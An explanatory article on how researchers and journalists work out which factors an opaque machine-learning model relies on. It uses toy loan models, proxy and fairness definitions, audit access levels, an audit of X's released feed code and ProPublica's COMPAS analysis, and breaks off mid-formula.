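# How researchers find out which factors an opaque machine-learning model relies on

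## What it means for a model to rely on a factor

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to make decisions, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and welfare offices use them to choose files for inspection. The language models behind chatbots are also machine-learning models. Many of these models are opaque. Sometimes that only means that the owner keeps the model secret. Often, though, even an owner with full access to the model can't say why one applicant got the loan and the next one didn't, because the decision depends on thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand.

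Statisticians, computer scientists, journalists and auditors have tried to find out which factors an opaque model relies on. They read source code, collect past decisions, change an input and run the model again, compute importance scores, look inside the model while it runs, build copies of it and, if it is a language model, ask it. Their findings can conflict even when everyone has done the work properly, because "the model relies on this" can mean several different things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that differences among definitions of relevance often matter more than differences among the algorithms that estimate it.

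### Written rules and learned weights

*Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (Kitchin, 2014) describes how Kitchin and his colleagues devised a rule for an ordinary program. They wanted to count Ireland's ghost estates, the housing developments that stood empty or half-built after the crash of 2008. No formula existed, so they defined a ghost estate as a development of ten or more houses, over half of them vacant or under construction. A programmer can write this rule as code and run it on a database of properties. Anyone can then read the code and see that the result depends on the number of houses and the share that are vacant or under construction, but not on the county.

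Suppose a programmer trains a model for the same job. She collects data on a few thousand estates that inspectors have already sorted into ghost and not ghost. Her code sets up a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and gives them random starting values. It runs the formula on the sorted estates, measures the error in its answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many times. The same code could produce weights that encode a rule close to the one Kitchin's group wrote down, or a rule that depends on the county, if most of the ghost estates in her examples happened to be in one county.

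People lump four different things together as "the algorithm". The source code contains the training procedure and the shape of the formula. The training data are the examples. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and the model file stores them. Running the same source code on different training data produces a different model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for how to investigate AI systems after an incident, lists the weights, the training settings, the training data and the code that ties them together as separate pieces of evidence. An investigator may well get one of them without the others.

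A factor is anything in a model's input that might influence its output. It can be a single entry on a form, such as age, or a property spread across many words, such as the formal style of a letter.

### Two small loan models

A hypothetical bank records two facts about each applicant, income and postcode, as either high or low. A high postcode is one in a well-off neighbourhood. Half the applicants have high incomes, half live in high postcodes, and the two facts agree for 90 applicants in 100. Model A approves anyone with a high income, and Model B approves anyone with a high income or a high postcode.

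| Applicants in 100 | Income | Postcode | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | high | high | approve | approve |
| 5 | high | low | approve | approve |
| 5 | low | high | refuse | approve |
| 45 | low | low | refuse | refuse |

Nobody needs a research method to understand either of these, so they are useful for checking what a given claim about a factor means.

### Four claims about a factor

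Someone who remarks that postcode "plays a role" in Model A could have any of four things in mind.

The weakest claim is that the model *receives* the postcode, which is true because the postcode is on the form. But a model can receive an entry without using it, as Model A does. The city of Rotterdam fed its welfare-fraud model hundreds of facts about each recipient, and one can tell very little from a list of those facts about which ones affected anyone's score.

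A second possible meaning is that the postcode *correlates* with the decision. This is also true of Model A, which approves 45 out of every 50 applicants (90%) in high postcodes and 5 out of every 50 (10%) in low ones. A reporter who had only the decisions and the addresses would see this gap of 80 percentage points and could easily conclude that the model decides by postcode. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, ran into a similar case in 2012, when it collected thousands of variants of the Obama campaign's emails, along with a survey of the people who had received them. It reported that, in one example, the campaign was targeting people by age. ProPublica's editor Scott Klein recalls in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014) that the reporters found out after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which correlates with age.

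A model can also rely on a factor that doesn't correlate with its decisions, though people notice this less. Suppose a model approves exactly those applicants whose income and postcode don't match. It approves 10% of applicants with high incomes and 10% of those with low ones, and the same is true for each type of postcode, so neither factor correlates with the decision. Yet switching either one reverses every decision. Raskutti and colleagues use the same construction, with two independent coin flips, to show that a factor can look irrelevant by itself but matter once the other is known.

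Another claim is that the model *represents* the postcode internally. A neural network processing an application computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier (a probe) to predict the postcode from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the postcode, but the rest of the network may not use it. A network could carry the postcode through its early stages and multiply it by zero at the end. In the loan example, a probe could do well even on a model that never received the postcode, because guessing the postcode from income is right nine times in ten.

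People usually want to know whether *changing* a factor changes the output. Changing the postcode on every application given to Model A changes none of its decisions. Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* describes a removal company's hiring system that receives each applicant's gender, ability to lift heavy weights, age, marital status and education. Men lift more on average, and both gender and lifting ability correlate with getting hired. The system approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces the gender entry on every woman's form with a random value, the number approved stays the same. When she does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The system therefore relies on lifting ability and ignores gender. This difference can decide a case under American discrimination law, because an employer may be able to defend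 a strength requirement as a business necessity.

### Reliance in one decision and on average

A model relies on a factor if changing that factor, alone or together with others, would change its output. The phrase "together with others" needs careful interpretation, but Model B shows why it is necessary.

If an applicant to Model B has a high income and a high postcode, switching either one to low still leaves the applicant approved, because the other is enough for approval. Switching both leads to a refusal. The two factors are redundant, so someone who tests one factor at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

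But if a decision relies on every factor in any joint change that reverses it, then it relies on everything. Changing income and postcode together reverses any decision of Model A, even though the postcode contributes nothing. We can avoid this by requiring the factor itself to make a difference. A decision relies on a factor if there is some set of other factors, possibly empty, such that changing the set alone leaves the output the same, but changing the set and the factor together alters it. In Model B's high–high case, changing the postcode alone does nothing, but changing income as well reverses the decision, so income qualifies. By symmetry, so does the postcode. Only income qualifies for an applicant with a high income and a low postcode, and the postcode never qualifies in Model A.

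The definition is simpler for the model as a whole. A model f relies on a factor if there is at least one pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in that factor and for which f(x) ≠ f(x′). By this definition, model B relies on both factors. A different applicant, with low income and low postcode, shows this, because switching either factor alone brings an approval. Raskutti and colleagues call the absence of any such pair a "global functional null", and they also define a local version restricted to inputs near a given one. A factor can make no difference near one applicant and still change the decision elsewhere.

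Redundancy and similar effects are common outside toy examples. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that is the mirror image of Model B because it accepts only people who are both old and well paid. For someone young and poor, changing age or income alone does nothing, but changing both reverses the result. They then trained a classifier on a standard set of American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and examined 19,537 people individually. For more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the outcome, so an investigator who changed one input at a time would have concluded that none of the inputs mattered.

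Averages describe how a model behaves across many applicants. Switching income alone changes 50 of Model B's decisions in 100 (the 45 low–low applicants and the 5 with high income and low postcode), switching postcode alone also changes 50, and switching both changes 90. These figures describe the model accurately, but they don't show what a particular high–high applicant's approval rested on. The choice of what to average also matters. Suppose an analyst replaces every income on Model A's forms with a random one. Half of all applicants now have the wrong income, and their decisions flip, but the overall approval rate stays at exactly 50%. Among people in low postcodes, the rate rises from 10% to 50%. An analyst who looked only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that income, the only factor Model A uses, has no influence.

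Some definitions of reliance use the model's average error rather than its individual outputs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" as a ratio comparing how well the model performs with and without an intervention on the data, so a value of 1 means no reliance. This suits a builder who wants to know which inputs improve the model's performance. It is less useful to someone whose application a bank refused, because a factor can change many decisions without changing the total number of mistakes.

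Any definition of this sort has to specify which output it means. If a model computes a score and the bank approves applicants above 600, a postcode that moves the score from 640 to 620 changes the score but not the decision. Real incomes also take more than two values, so a finding of no effect covers only the changes researchers tried. Raising income by a thousand may do nothing, while raising it by thirty thousand has a large effect.

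### Proxies

A proxy is an input that carries information about another factor, as postcode does about income. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) uses the classic example of redlining to separate direct from indirect influence. A lender ignores race but uses postcode, which in a segregated city largely reveals an applicant's race. Changing the applicant's race on the form, if the form records it, would not affect the decision, so race has no direct influence. It still has an indirect influence through postcode, and people of different races get very different results.

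To measure indirect influence, Adler and colleagues alter the other inputs as little as possible until those inputs no longer predict the hidden factor. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data and record how much accuracy it loses. In Model A's case, let the hidden factor be postcode. Income predicts postcode, since 90% of people in high postcodes have high incomes and only 10% in low ones do. Bringing both groups to 50% means altering the incomes of 40 in every 100 applicants, and Model A then reverses its decisions on those 40. Postcode therefore has a large indirect influence on Model A, although it has no direct influence.

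A large value of the measure does not mean that Model A relies on postcode. The value would be just as large for any model that uses income, however good the reasons for using it, because the measure detects uneven results across neighbourhoods. That unevenness is well worth knowing about, but it does not show whether income is a legitimate factor in the model or a stand-in for something the bank may not use. It is clearer to say that the redlining lender relies on postcode and that postcode is a proxy for race. Deleting the race entry does not stop postcode from being a proxy, which is why Datta and colleagues say that keeping protected attributes out of a classifier is not enough to avoid discrimination.

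Definitions of fairness divide along the same line, as Raskutti and colleagues set out. "Demographic parity" requires decisions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. If the law protected people from discrimination by postcode, Model A would miss that standard by 80 percentage points. "Individual fairness", on their reading, requires the output to stay the same when the attribute changes and everything else stays fixed, and Model A meets this requirement fully. Two auditors using these different definitions could therefore reach opposite verdicts on Model A without either making an error. "Counterfactual fairness" concerns the effect of intervening on the attribute and letting the consequences follow, for instance when a change of income leads someone to move house.

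### When records cannot tell two models apart

Models A and B give the same answer for 95 applicants in 100. They differ only on the five with a low income and a high postcode. If income and postcode always agreed, there would be no such applicants, and nobody could tell from past decisions, however many, which model the bank was using.

Raskutti and colleagues give a minimal example of this. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data. One model outputs x₂, and another outputs the average of x₁ and x₂. The two models always agree on real data, but they can differ on inputs that never occur. Given x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns 1. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) makes the same point with three credit models and a population in which the young earn little and the old earn more. All three models make nearly identical predictions on real people,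 so telling them apart requires testing them on invented people who break the link between age and income.

*Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) defines reliance statistically rather than by intervention: reliance on a factor is at its baseline when the average decision does not vary with that factor among cases alike in everything else. This gives the right result for Model A in the 90% population, because postcode makes no difference among people with equal incomes. But the definition fails if the agreement rises to 100%, because people with the same postcode then all have the same income, so income also comes out at the baseline. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) contrasts the two approaches, which it calls interventional and distributional, on an admissions procedure that uses two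 course scores with the same content.

Testing the models on invented applicants is useful because populations change. If a cheap housing block goes up in a rich district, Model B will approve its low-income tenants and Model A will turn them down, and a bank that had looked only at its records would have no warning. One fair objection is that the difference between the models affects nobody if no such applicant ever applies. Another is that a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training examples may be close to arbitrary.

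### What an investigator can reach

An investigator's access to a model determines which of these claims she can check. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, she can read and alter the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include some activations or the probabilities behind an answer. "Outside-the-box" access, a term they coined, covers the source code, training data and documentation, from which she can learn how the model was developed.

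Other papers define the levels of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access but usually leaves out the training data, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* includes the training data. A report of a "white-box audit" is therefore of little use unless it lists what the auditor had access to.

Checking for a correlation requires only a set of decisions and some facts about the people concerned, while finding out what a model represents requires looking at its activations. Black-box access is enough, in principle, to establish reliance, and four queries are enough for Models A and B. In practice, there are too many combinations to test them all. A form with sixty yes-or-no entries can be filled in more than a billion billion ways, and a language model accepts any text. Casper and colleagues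 stress that the auditor must therefore choose which inputs to try, and that the results inherit the biases of that choice. They also point out that an outsider can't test a model separately from the filters around it, so she measures the reliance of the whole system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, because it yields evidence about the very system in use, and because an auditor can ask a machine the same question a thousand times, which she couldn't do with a hiring manager. The two positions are compatible, because finding two inputs that differ only in one factor and produce different outputs proves reliance on that factor, while failing to find such a pair is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on it.

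Outsiders seldom get access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the model's owner is typically the one with white-box access, and an outside regulator called in after an incident typically starts with inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties who examine the most advanced systems often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that safeguards on a released model can hide its capabilities, and that query limits can leave an evaluator with too few results for a statistical finding.

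Two earlier lists of approaches come from people who mostly had little access to the systems they studied. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, written for journalists, Nicholas Diakopoulos recommended reverse engineering, which means varying a system's inputs, recording its outputs and working towards a theory of how it turns one into the other. He separated cases where the reporter sees both inputs and outputs from cases where she sees only outputs. His examples were search suggestions, campaign emails, online prices, executives' share-trading plans and the iPhone's spelling correction. In the spelling case, the phone's programming interface and the phone itself gave different corrections, so the reporter had to simulate a person typing. He also urged reporters to interview designers and read documents. Kitchin lists six ways to research an algorithm: examine the source code, write such code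 oneself and reflect on the experience, reverse engineer the system, interview or observe the programmers, study the laws, institutions and technology around it, and study its effects in the world. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Study Algorithms* (2015), the last includes watching how users change their behaviour or try to game the system. Kitchin recommends combining the methods, since each has gaps that another may fill. Neither list includes altering the internal workings of a trained model.

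## Reading the source code

Suppose the bank hands over its source code. An investigator can see that the program takes income and postcode from the application form and passes both to the model. She may also find a line that refuses anyone under 18 before the model runs, and another that sends very large loans to a human clerk. These rules are written out in full in the code, so she can state exactly when each one applies. But she can't tell whether the bank has Model A, which uses only income, or Model B, which approves an applicant on either factor, because the difference lies in the model's weights.

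Source code provides the strongest evidence about inputs that never reach the model. If the program deletes the postcode before training and again before every decision, an investigator can conclude without running any tests that the model can't rely on the postcode entry. Income may still carry information about the postcode, however. Seeing in the code that the postcode reaches the model doesn't establish whether the model relies on it, as the example of Model A showed.

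Even the hand-written parts of the code may not show exactly what the system does. Companies often keep settings outside the code so that engineers can adjust a running system without rewriting it. For example, a line of code might multiply a score by a number stored in a separate file on the company's servers. The code usually supplies a default value, but the running system may override it. Researchers also have to assume that the company runs the code it handed over.

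### Whether disclosure is worth having

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Legal scholars had been asking for more transparency about automated decisions for twenty years, and disclosing source code was the most obvious way to provide it.

Reading the source code is not enough, partly because most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Machine learning makes this harder because the learned rule isn't in the code at all. Kroll and colleagues also point out that a traveller pulled aside by airport staff may read the published selection rule and still wonder whether the rule or an official picked her. To find out, she would need the input data and the whole operating environment as well as a log of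 the program's actions, because a program's behaviour can depend on the time, the files on the machine or the other software running there.

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary because an agency can prove some things about a program while keeping it secret. The agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the program without revealing it. With each decision, it can then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the program fixed by the commitment produced this outcome from this person's data, without revealing the program or the data. Kroll and colleagues apply such tools to the American lottery for diversity visas. The tools establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency announced a set of rules and applied the same rules to everyone. They also favor secrecy in some cases, since tax cheats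 could use a published audit rule to avoid an audit.

This answers the traveller's worry well, but it helps much less with finding out what a model relies on. A bank could prove that it ran the same sealed model on every applicant even if that model decided by postcode. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule a good one, but they think an agency could also prove that its program doesn't use a given attribute, such as race. The system has to be designed for such proofs from the start, though, and investigators usually arrive after it is running.

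Code can be worth disclosing even if it isn't sufficient on its own. Studies of a feed's output can show that the feed has an effect, but they don't locate the cause. Nature Asia (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of the social network X in which switching on the recommendation algorithm seemed to move political opinions in a conservative direction. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, argue that code can help to show whether a skew comes from the way the system gathers posts, the ranking weights, paid verification or a curated list. The distinction matters legally because American and European law shield platforms from liability for what their users post but not for the platforms' own design decisions. Kroll himself later became more hopeful about reading software, arguing in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that algorithms are fundamentally understandable,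 which would leave companies with less of an excuse for not explaining theirs.

Few researchers have had the chance to study the source code of a large system. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review by Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, who went through 176 audits of algorithms and found only one in which researchers inspected source code directly, that of 59 open-source mobile news apps. None of the audits involved reading the code of a recommender system, which is software that chooses what to show each user.

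### Walking backwards through X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code behind its For You feed in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the feed would probably show. The company updated the release in July 2023 and again in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services, too many to read in full.

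The researchers read the code backwards. They first listed the components that X had described as live or recently changed. Then they started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each component's information upstream until the trail ended inside the repository or led out of it. They call it a dead end when running code depends on something missing from the release. They also set aside any code that the live feed never calls, a step they call the reachability check. Anthropic's Claude models helped them trace references between files, and the researchers verified every claim about the code themselves.

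They sorted what they found into four classes of inspectability:

| Class | What the release contains | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours | 0 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | 3 |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service or model | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts | 6 |
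| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds | 4 |

One post's journey shows how the classes mix. Bekavac and Mayer followed a reply by a paying subscriber, on its way to a viewer who doesn't follow that subscriber. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each feed. Settings outside the code determine which sources it draws on and how many posts each one supplies, and several of the sources query indexes that aren't in the release. The age filter, by contrast, is fully visible: the reply must be less than 48 hours old. Next, a model called Navi predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. Navi runs on a server outside the release, so the code contains the request and the shape of the answer but none of the calculation. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.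 It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅)

If X uses the default values, the two factors together leave 56.25% of the original score. But X can't be using all the defaults, because all 30 ranking weights in the code default to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero. The code therefore shows which kinds of engagement the system predicts, but not which ones raise a post's score or whether a reply counts for more than a like.

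Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in all, 10 of them in the two least inspectable classes, as the table shows. They include the ranking models, the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, the list of evergreen posts, and the switches that turn Grok's labels and other components on or off. The freshness rule is about the only important step the post goes through that an outsider could reproduce exactly.

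The reachability check prevented a different mistake, which was to treat unused code as part of the feed. When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left three old pipelines in the repository that nothing in the new feed calls. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the release no longer defines, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranking system and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who only searched the files could have wrongly reported that X suppresses its competitors and hides the settings. Bekavac and Mayer admit that they would have made such errors without the check. The check follows only the pipelines that the release registers, and X may deploy others.

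### Paid verification and the political label

Anyone can buy a blue checkmark on X, and many people suspect that having one helps their posts reach more people. The ranking code published in March 2023 multiplied a verified author's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Because the rule is written out in the code, reading it is enough to establish that the score relied on verification, at least in the published version.

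Source code doesn't necessarily reveal how much a factor affects a post's reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience, because users react to what the feed shows them and the algorithm then reacts to the users. The gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

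By September 2025 the multipliers had disappeared. The files still contained a rule exempting verified authors from a filter, but that filter is in one of the abandoned pipelines. In the live feed, verification status is now one of the inputs to Navi. The code therefore shows only that the model receives the factor, which is the weakest of the four claims about a factor. The checkmark might raise the scores of paying accounts, lower them or have no effect. To test this, Bekavac and Mayer propose that X supply Navi's scores for matched posts with the verification status switched on and off. One written rule remains outside the feed, in the released code for push notifications, which still calls a 2023 service that puts verified accounts' posts first by default.

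In the second example, by contrast, the code supports a denial. When X switches Grok's labelling on, it attaches 13 annotations to each post, including one for political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. In a comment beside the definition, an engineer states that X uses this label only for metrics and that it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer checked the release and found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses the label. Someone who had seen only the list of annotations could have wrongly concluded that the label affected recommendations.

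The released code does not use the political label to rank posts, but it can log how many left, right and neutral posts the feed served to a viewer, along with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. X also stores the label where services outside the release could read it, so reading the released code cannot show whether the label is used elsewhere. The release also doesn't define what makes a post "left", because Grok assigns the label internally and the code receives only the result.

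*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, recounts how Twitter deleted from its public repository in 2023 the code that counted how often the feed served tweets from specific groups of users. The article's sarcasm about the deletion is reasonable, since removing code from the public copy doesn't establish that the company stopped counting.

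### The 2026 repository

In January 2026 X published rewritten code for its recommender in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse it because they had already begun their study and X's transparency pages referred to the older repository. The 13 dead ends and 30 zero weights they found therefore apply only to the older repository.

X adapted its new ranking model, Phoenix, from the Grok-1 language model. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. In the repository's introductory file, the README, X (2026) claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that a programmer chose to compute as an input to the model, such as an author's reputation score. Phoenix learns instead from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. If this description is right, researchers can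 now learn less from the code about which factors the model relies on. The older code contained named inputs that a reader could list, whereas a history of engagement may carry almost any information about a person.

The claim also covers only what goes into Phoenix, and people still decide what happens to its predictions. According to the same README, the system computes a weighted sum of the predicted actions, with negative weights for actions such as blocking or reporting an author, and lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. The blog Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the code of the May 2026 release. The README also lists verification status among the information that the system fetches about each author, but doesn't describe what Phoenix does with it.

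"Weights" can mean either the multipliers in that sum, which engineers choose, or the numbers that Phoenix learned in training. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) found that the January release contained neither, nor any training data or advertising code, although Musk had promised the code for advertising posts too. In May X added a small trained version of Phoenix, with only two layers, so that outsiders could run the program from end to end. X included the formula for the sum in that release's README, but not the values of the multipliers.

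X finally published the multipliers on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026). The trained weights of the Phoenix model that X runs appear to have stayed private. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, lists them among the omissions, along with the prompts for X's content-labelling system and several severity cutoffs that X had blanked out. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* adds that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers couldn't learn to evade them.

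The multipliers fill the kind of gap that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older repository, but on their own they don't show how much each action contributes to a post's score. Suppose Phoenix predicts a 4% chance that a user will like a post and a 0.1% chance that she will copy its link. If the multiplier is 1 for the like and 40 for the copied link, each contributes 0.04 to the score. The forty-fold difference in the multipliers cancels out because people rarely copy links. The multipliers also don't show what about the post or the user led Phoenix to those predictions. Finding that out requires the learned weights or at least a chance to run the model.

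The August release also doesn't prove that X runs the published code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to bring in outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X gave outside researchers early access and that they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer on their own. That is good evidence that the code works, but a model they trained themselves has its own weights and may behave differently from the one on X's servers.

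### An input in the code that does nothing

A researcher who has the code and weights and is free to run everything can still misjudge a model by only reading its code. In *Discover, Falsify, Revise*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs that AI agents wrote to predict how cells respond to chemical compounds. Each program receives measurements of untreated cells from the same laboratory plate, the identity of the compound and the dose. An agent writes a program, trains it, looks at the score and revises it. The agents mostly get feedback on how well the program predicts, so they don't have to check whether it uses the compound.

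On one dataset, the program with the best selection score reached a correlation of 0.3153 between its predictions and the measured responses, on data not used to select it. Li and colleagues then shuffled the compounds so that the trained model received the wrong one for each example. The correlation didn't change at all in any of five retrained versions, but shuffling the measurements of untreated cells lowered it by about 0.20. A model given only the untreated-cell measurements scored 0.3142, so the winning program was effectively predicting a drug's effects without using information about the drug.

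Yet the code contained an attention layer that supposedly brought the compound in. An attention layer compares a query with a set of stored items, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the items. Here the compound supplied the query, but the set held only one item. For any comparison score s, that item's weight was eˢ/eˢ = 1, so the layer returned the same item for every compound.

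Li and colleagues built an automatic checker that found this defect in the code, but the defect happened to be visible to anyone who knows the arithmetic of attention. In a wider sample of 48 generated programs, another program had a route for the compound without this defect, yet its predictions still did not depend on the compound. The other 47 changed their predictions when the compound changed, so they meet the definition of relying on it. There was clear evidence for only 20 of the 48, on both held-out parts of the data, that the correct compound made the predictions more accurate.

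The study also shows that the same code, trained on different data, can produce models that appear to rely on different inputs, a difference that someone reading only the code could not detect. Li and colleagues selected ten designs on one collection of cell data, then retrained them unchanged on data from an independent experiment. All 50 retrained models passed a test for using the dose. None passed the test for using the compound's identity, although on the original data 35 of 50 had passed on one held-out part and 10 of 50 on the other. Failing a threshold test doesn't prove that a model ignores an input, and the result holds only for the replacement compounds they tried.

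### Documents, designers and the law

Documentation sometimes contains details missing from the code. After the 2023 release, a README in a companion repository gave the engagement weights. Bekavac and Mayer report that, by those figures, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster engaged with it. Designers can also explain what a component is for and when they changed it, which may save an outsider weeks of reading.

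Bekavac and Mayer used X's help pages and its staff's public posts only to decide where to look, and based no claims about the code on them. This seems right, since designers describe the system they intended, and the running system may have changed. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the older public repository received two substantive updates in the years that followed. Names can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer mention leaked files from Meta's AI agent Muse in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press. Similarly, researchers can't tell what Grok's "slop" and "spam" labels cover without seeing the definitions.

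X published its code voluntarily, but most companies don't publish theirs. The EU's Digital Services Act may give investigators another way to examine these systems. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic, and vetted researchers can request non-public data needed to study systemic risks. The Act neither names source code among the data researchers may request nor excludes it. A legal right to data doesn't guarantee access, however. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

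Bekavac and Mayer list the missing information that could be requested under the Act, such as the production values of the 30 weights, Grok's prompts and label definitions, and a record of which pipelines actually run. X has Grok label each post once and stores the result. Running the same model on the same post again might produce a different label, so an auditor would need the stored labels as well as the code and the model to reconstruct why a particular post appeared in somebody's feed.

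## Studying the decisions of deployed systems

X is unusual in publishing its code. An investigator who studies a court, a hospital or a welfare office usually gets only records of its system's past decisions, which include some facts about each person, the score the system gave and sometimes what happened to the person later. She can't choose the inputs, so she can study only the combinations of factors found in those records.

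### When a regression points to the wrong factor

In loan Model A, the gap of 80 percentage points between high and low postcodes disappears when an analyst compares applicants with equal incomes. A regression makes this kind of comparison for many factors at once. It fits a formula that predicts the decision from the recorded factors. The formula gives each factor a coefficient, which estimates how much the decision shifts with that factor among people who are alike in the other factors.

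An analyst can compare people who are alike in other factors only if she has data on those factors, and only as precisely as the records measure them. Suppose a court's risk score flags all defendants under 22 and no one else. The analyst knows each defendant's race, but for age she knows only whether the person is under 25. Of 100 Black defendants under 25, 60 are under 22, and of 100 white defendants under 25, 40 are. When she uses a regression to compare defendants in the same age group, she finds that the score flags 60% of the Black defendants under 25 and 40% of the white ones. She attributes the 20-point gap to race, even though race is not an input to the score. Data on a million more defendants would give her the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error, whereas exact ages would remove the gap.

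Adding a factor to the regression can also mislead a researcher. If she studies a redlining lender and includes postcode, the regression will show no effect of race. That is correct for direct influence, but it hides the indirect influence through postcode that she was looking for.

### COMPAS and the shape of the age curve

American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. The formula is based on criminological research rather than machine learning, but outsiders face the same difficulty in studying it as they would with a private learned model.

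ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. They checked 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75%.

The reporters then fitted a regression to 6,172 of these defendants. With p as the probability of a medium or high score, it begins:

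log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 1.308 × under 25 − 1.356 × over 45 + 0.269 × prior crimes + …

"Black" and the two age terms are 1 if they apply and 0 if they don't. The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. For a white man between 25 and 45 with no prior crimes who was charged with a felony and didn't reoffend, the formula gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For a Black man with the same details, it gives 26%. ProPublica reported this difference by saying that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. But the percentage depends heavily on which defendants one compares. If both men are under 25 and have five prior crimes, the chances are 76% and 83%, so the Black man is only 10% more likely to get a higher score.

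ProPublica's better-known finding was that COMPAS's mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, attributed the finding to faulty statistics. A medium or high score did predict reoffending about equally well for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants who received one reoffended, as did 59% of the white ones.

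These figures are compatible because they are linked by arithmetic. If b is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

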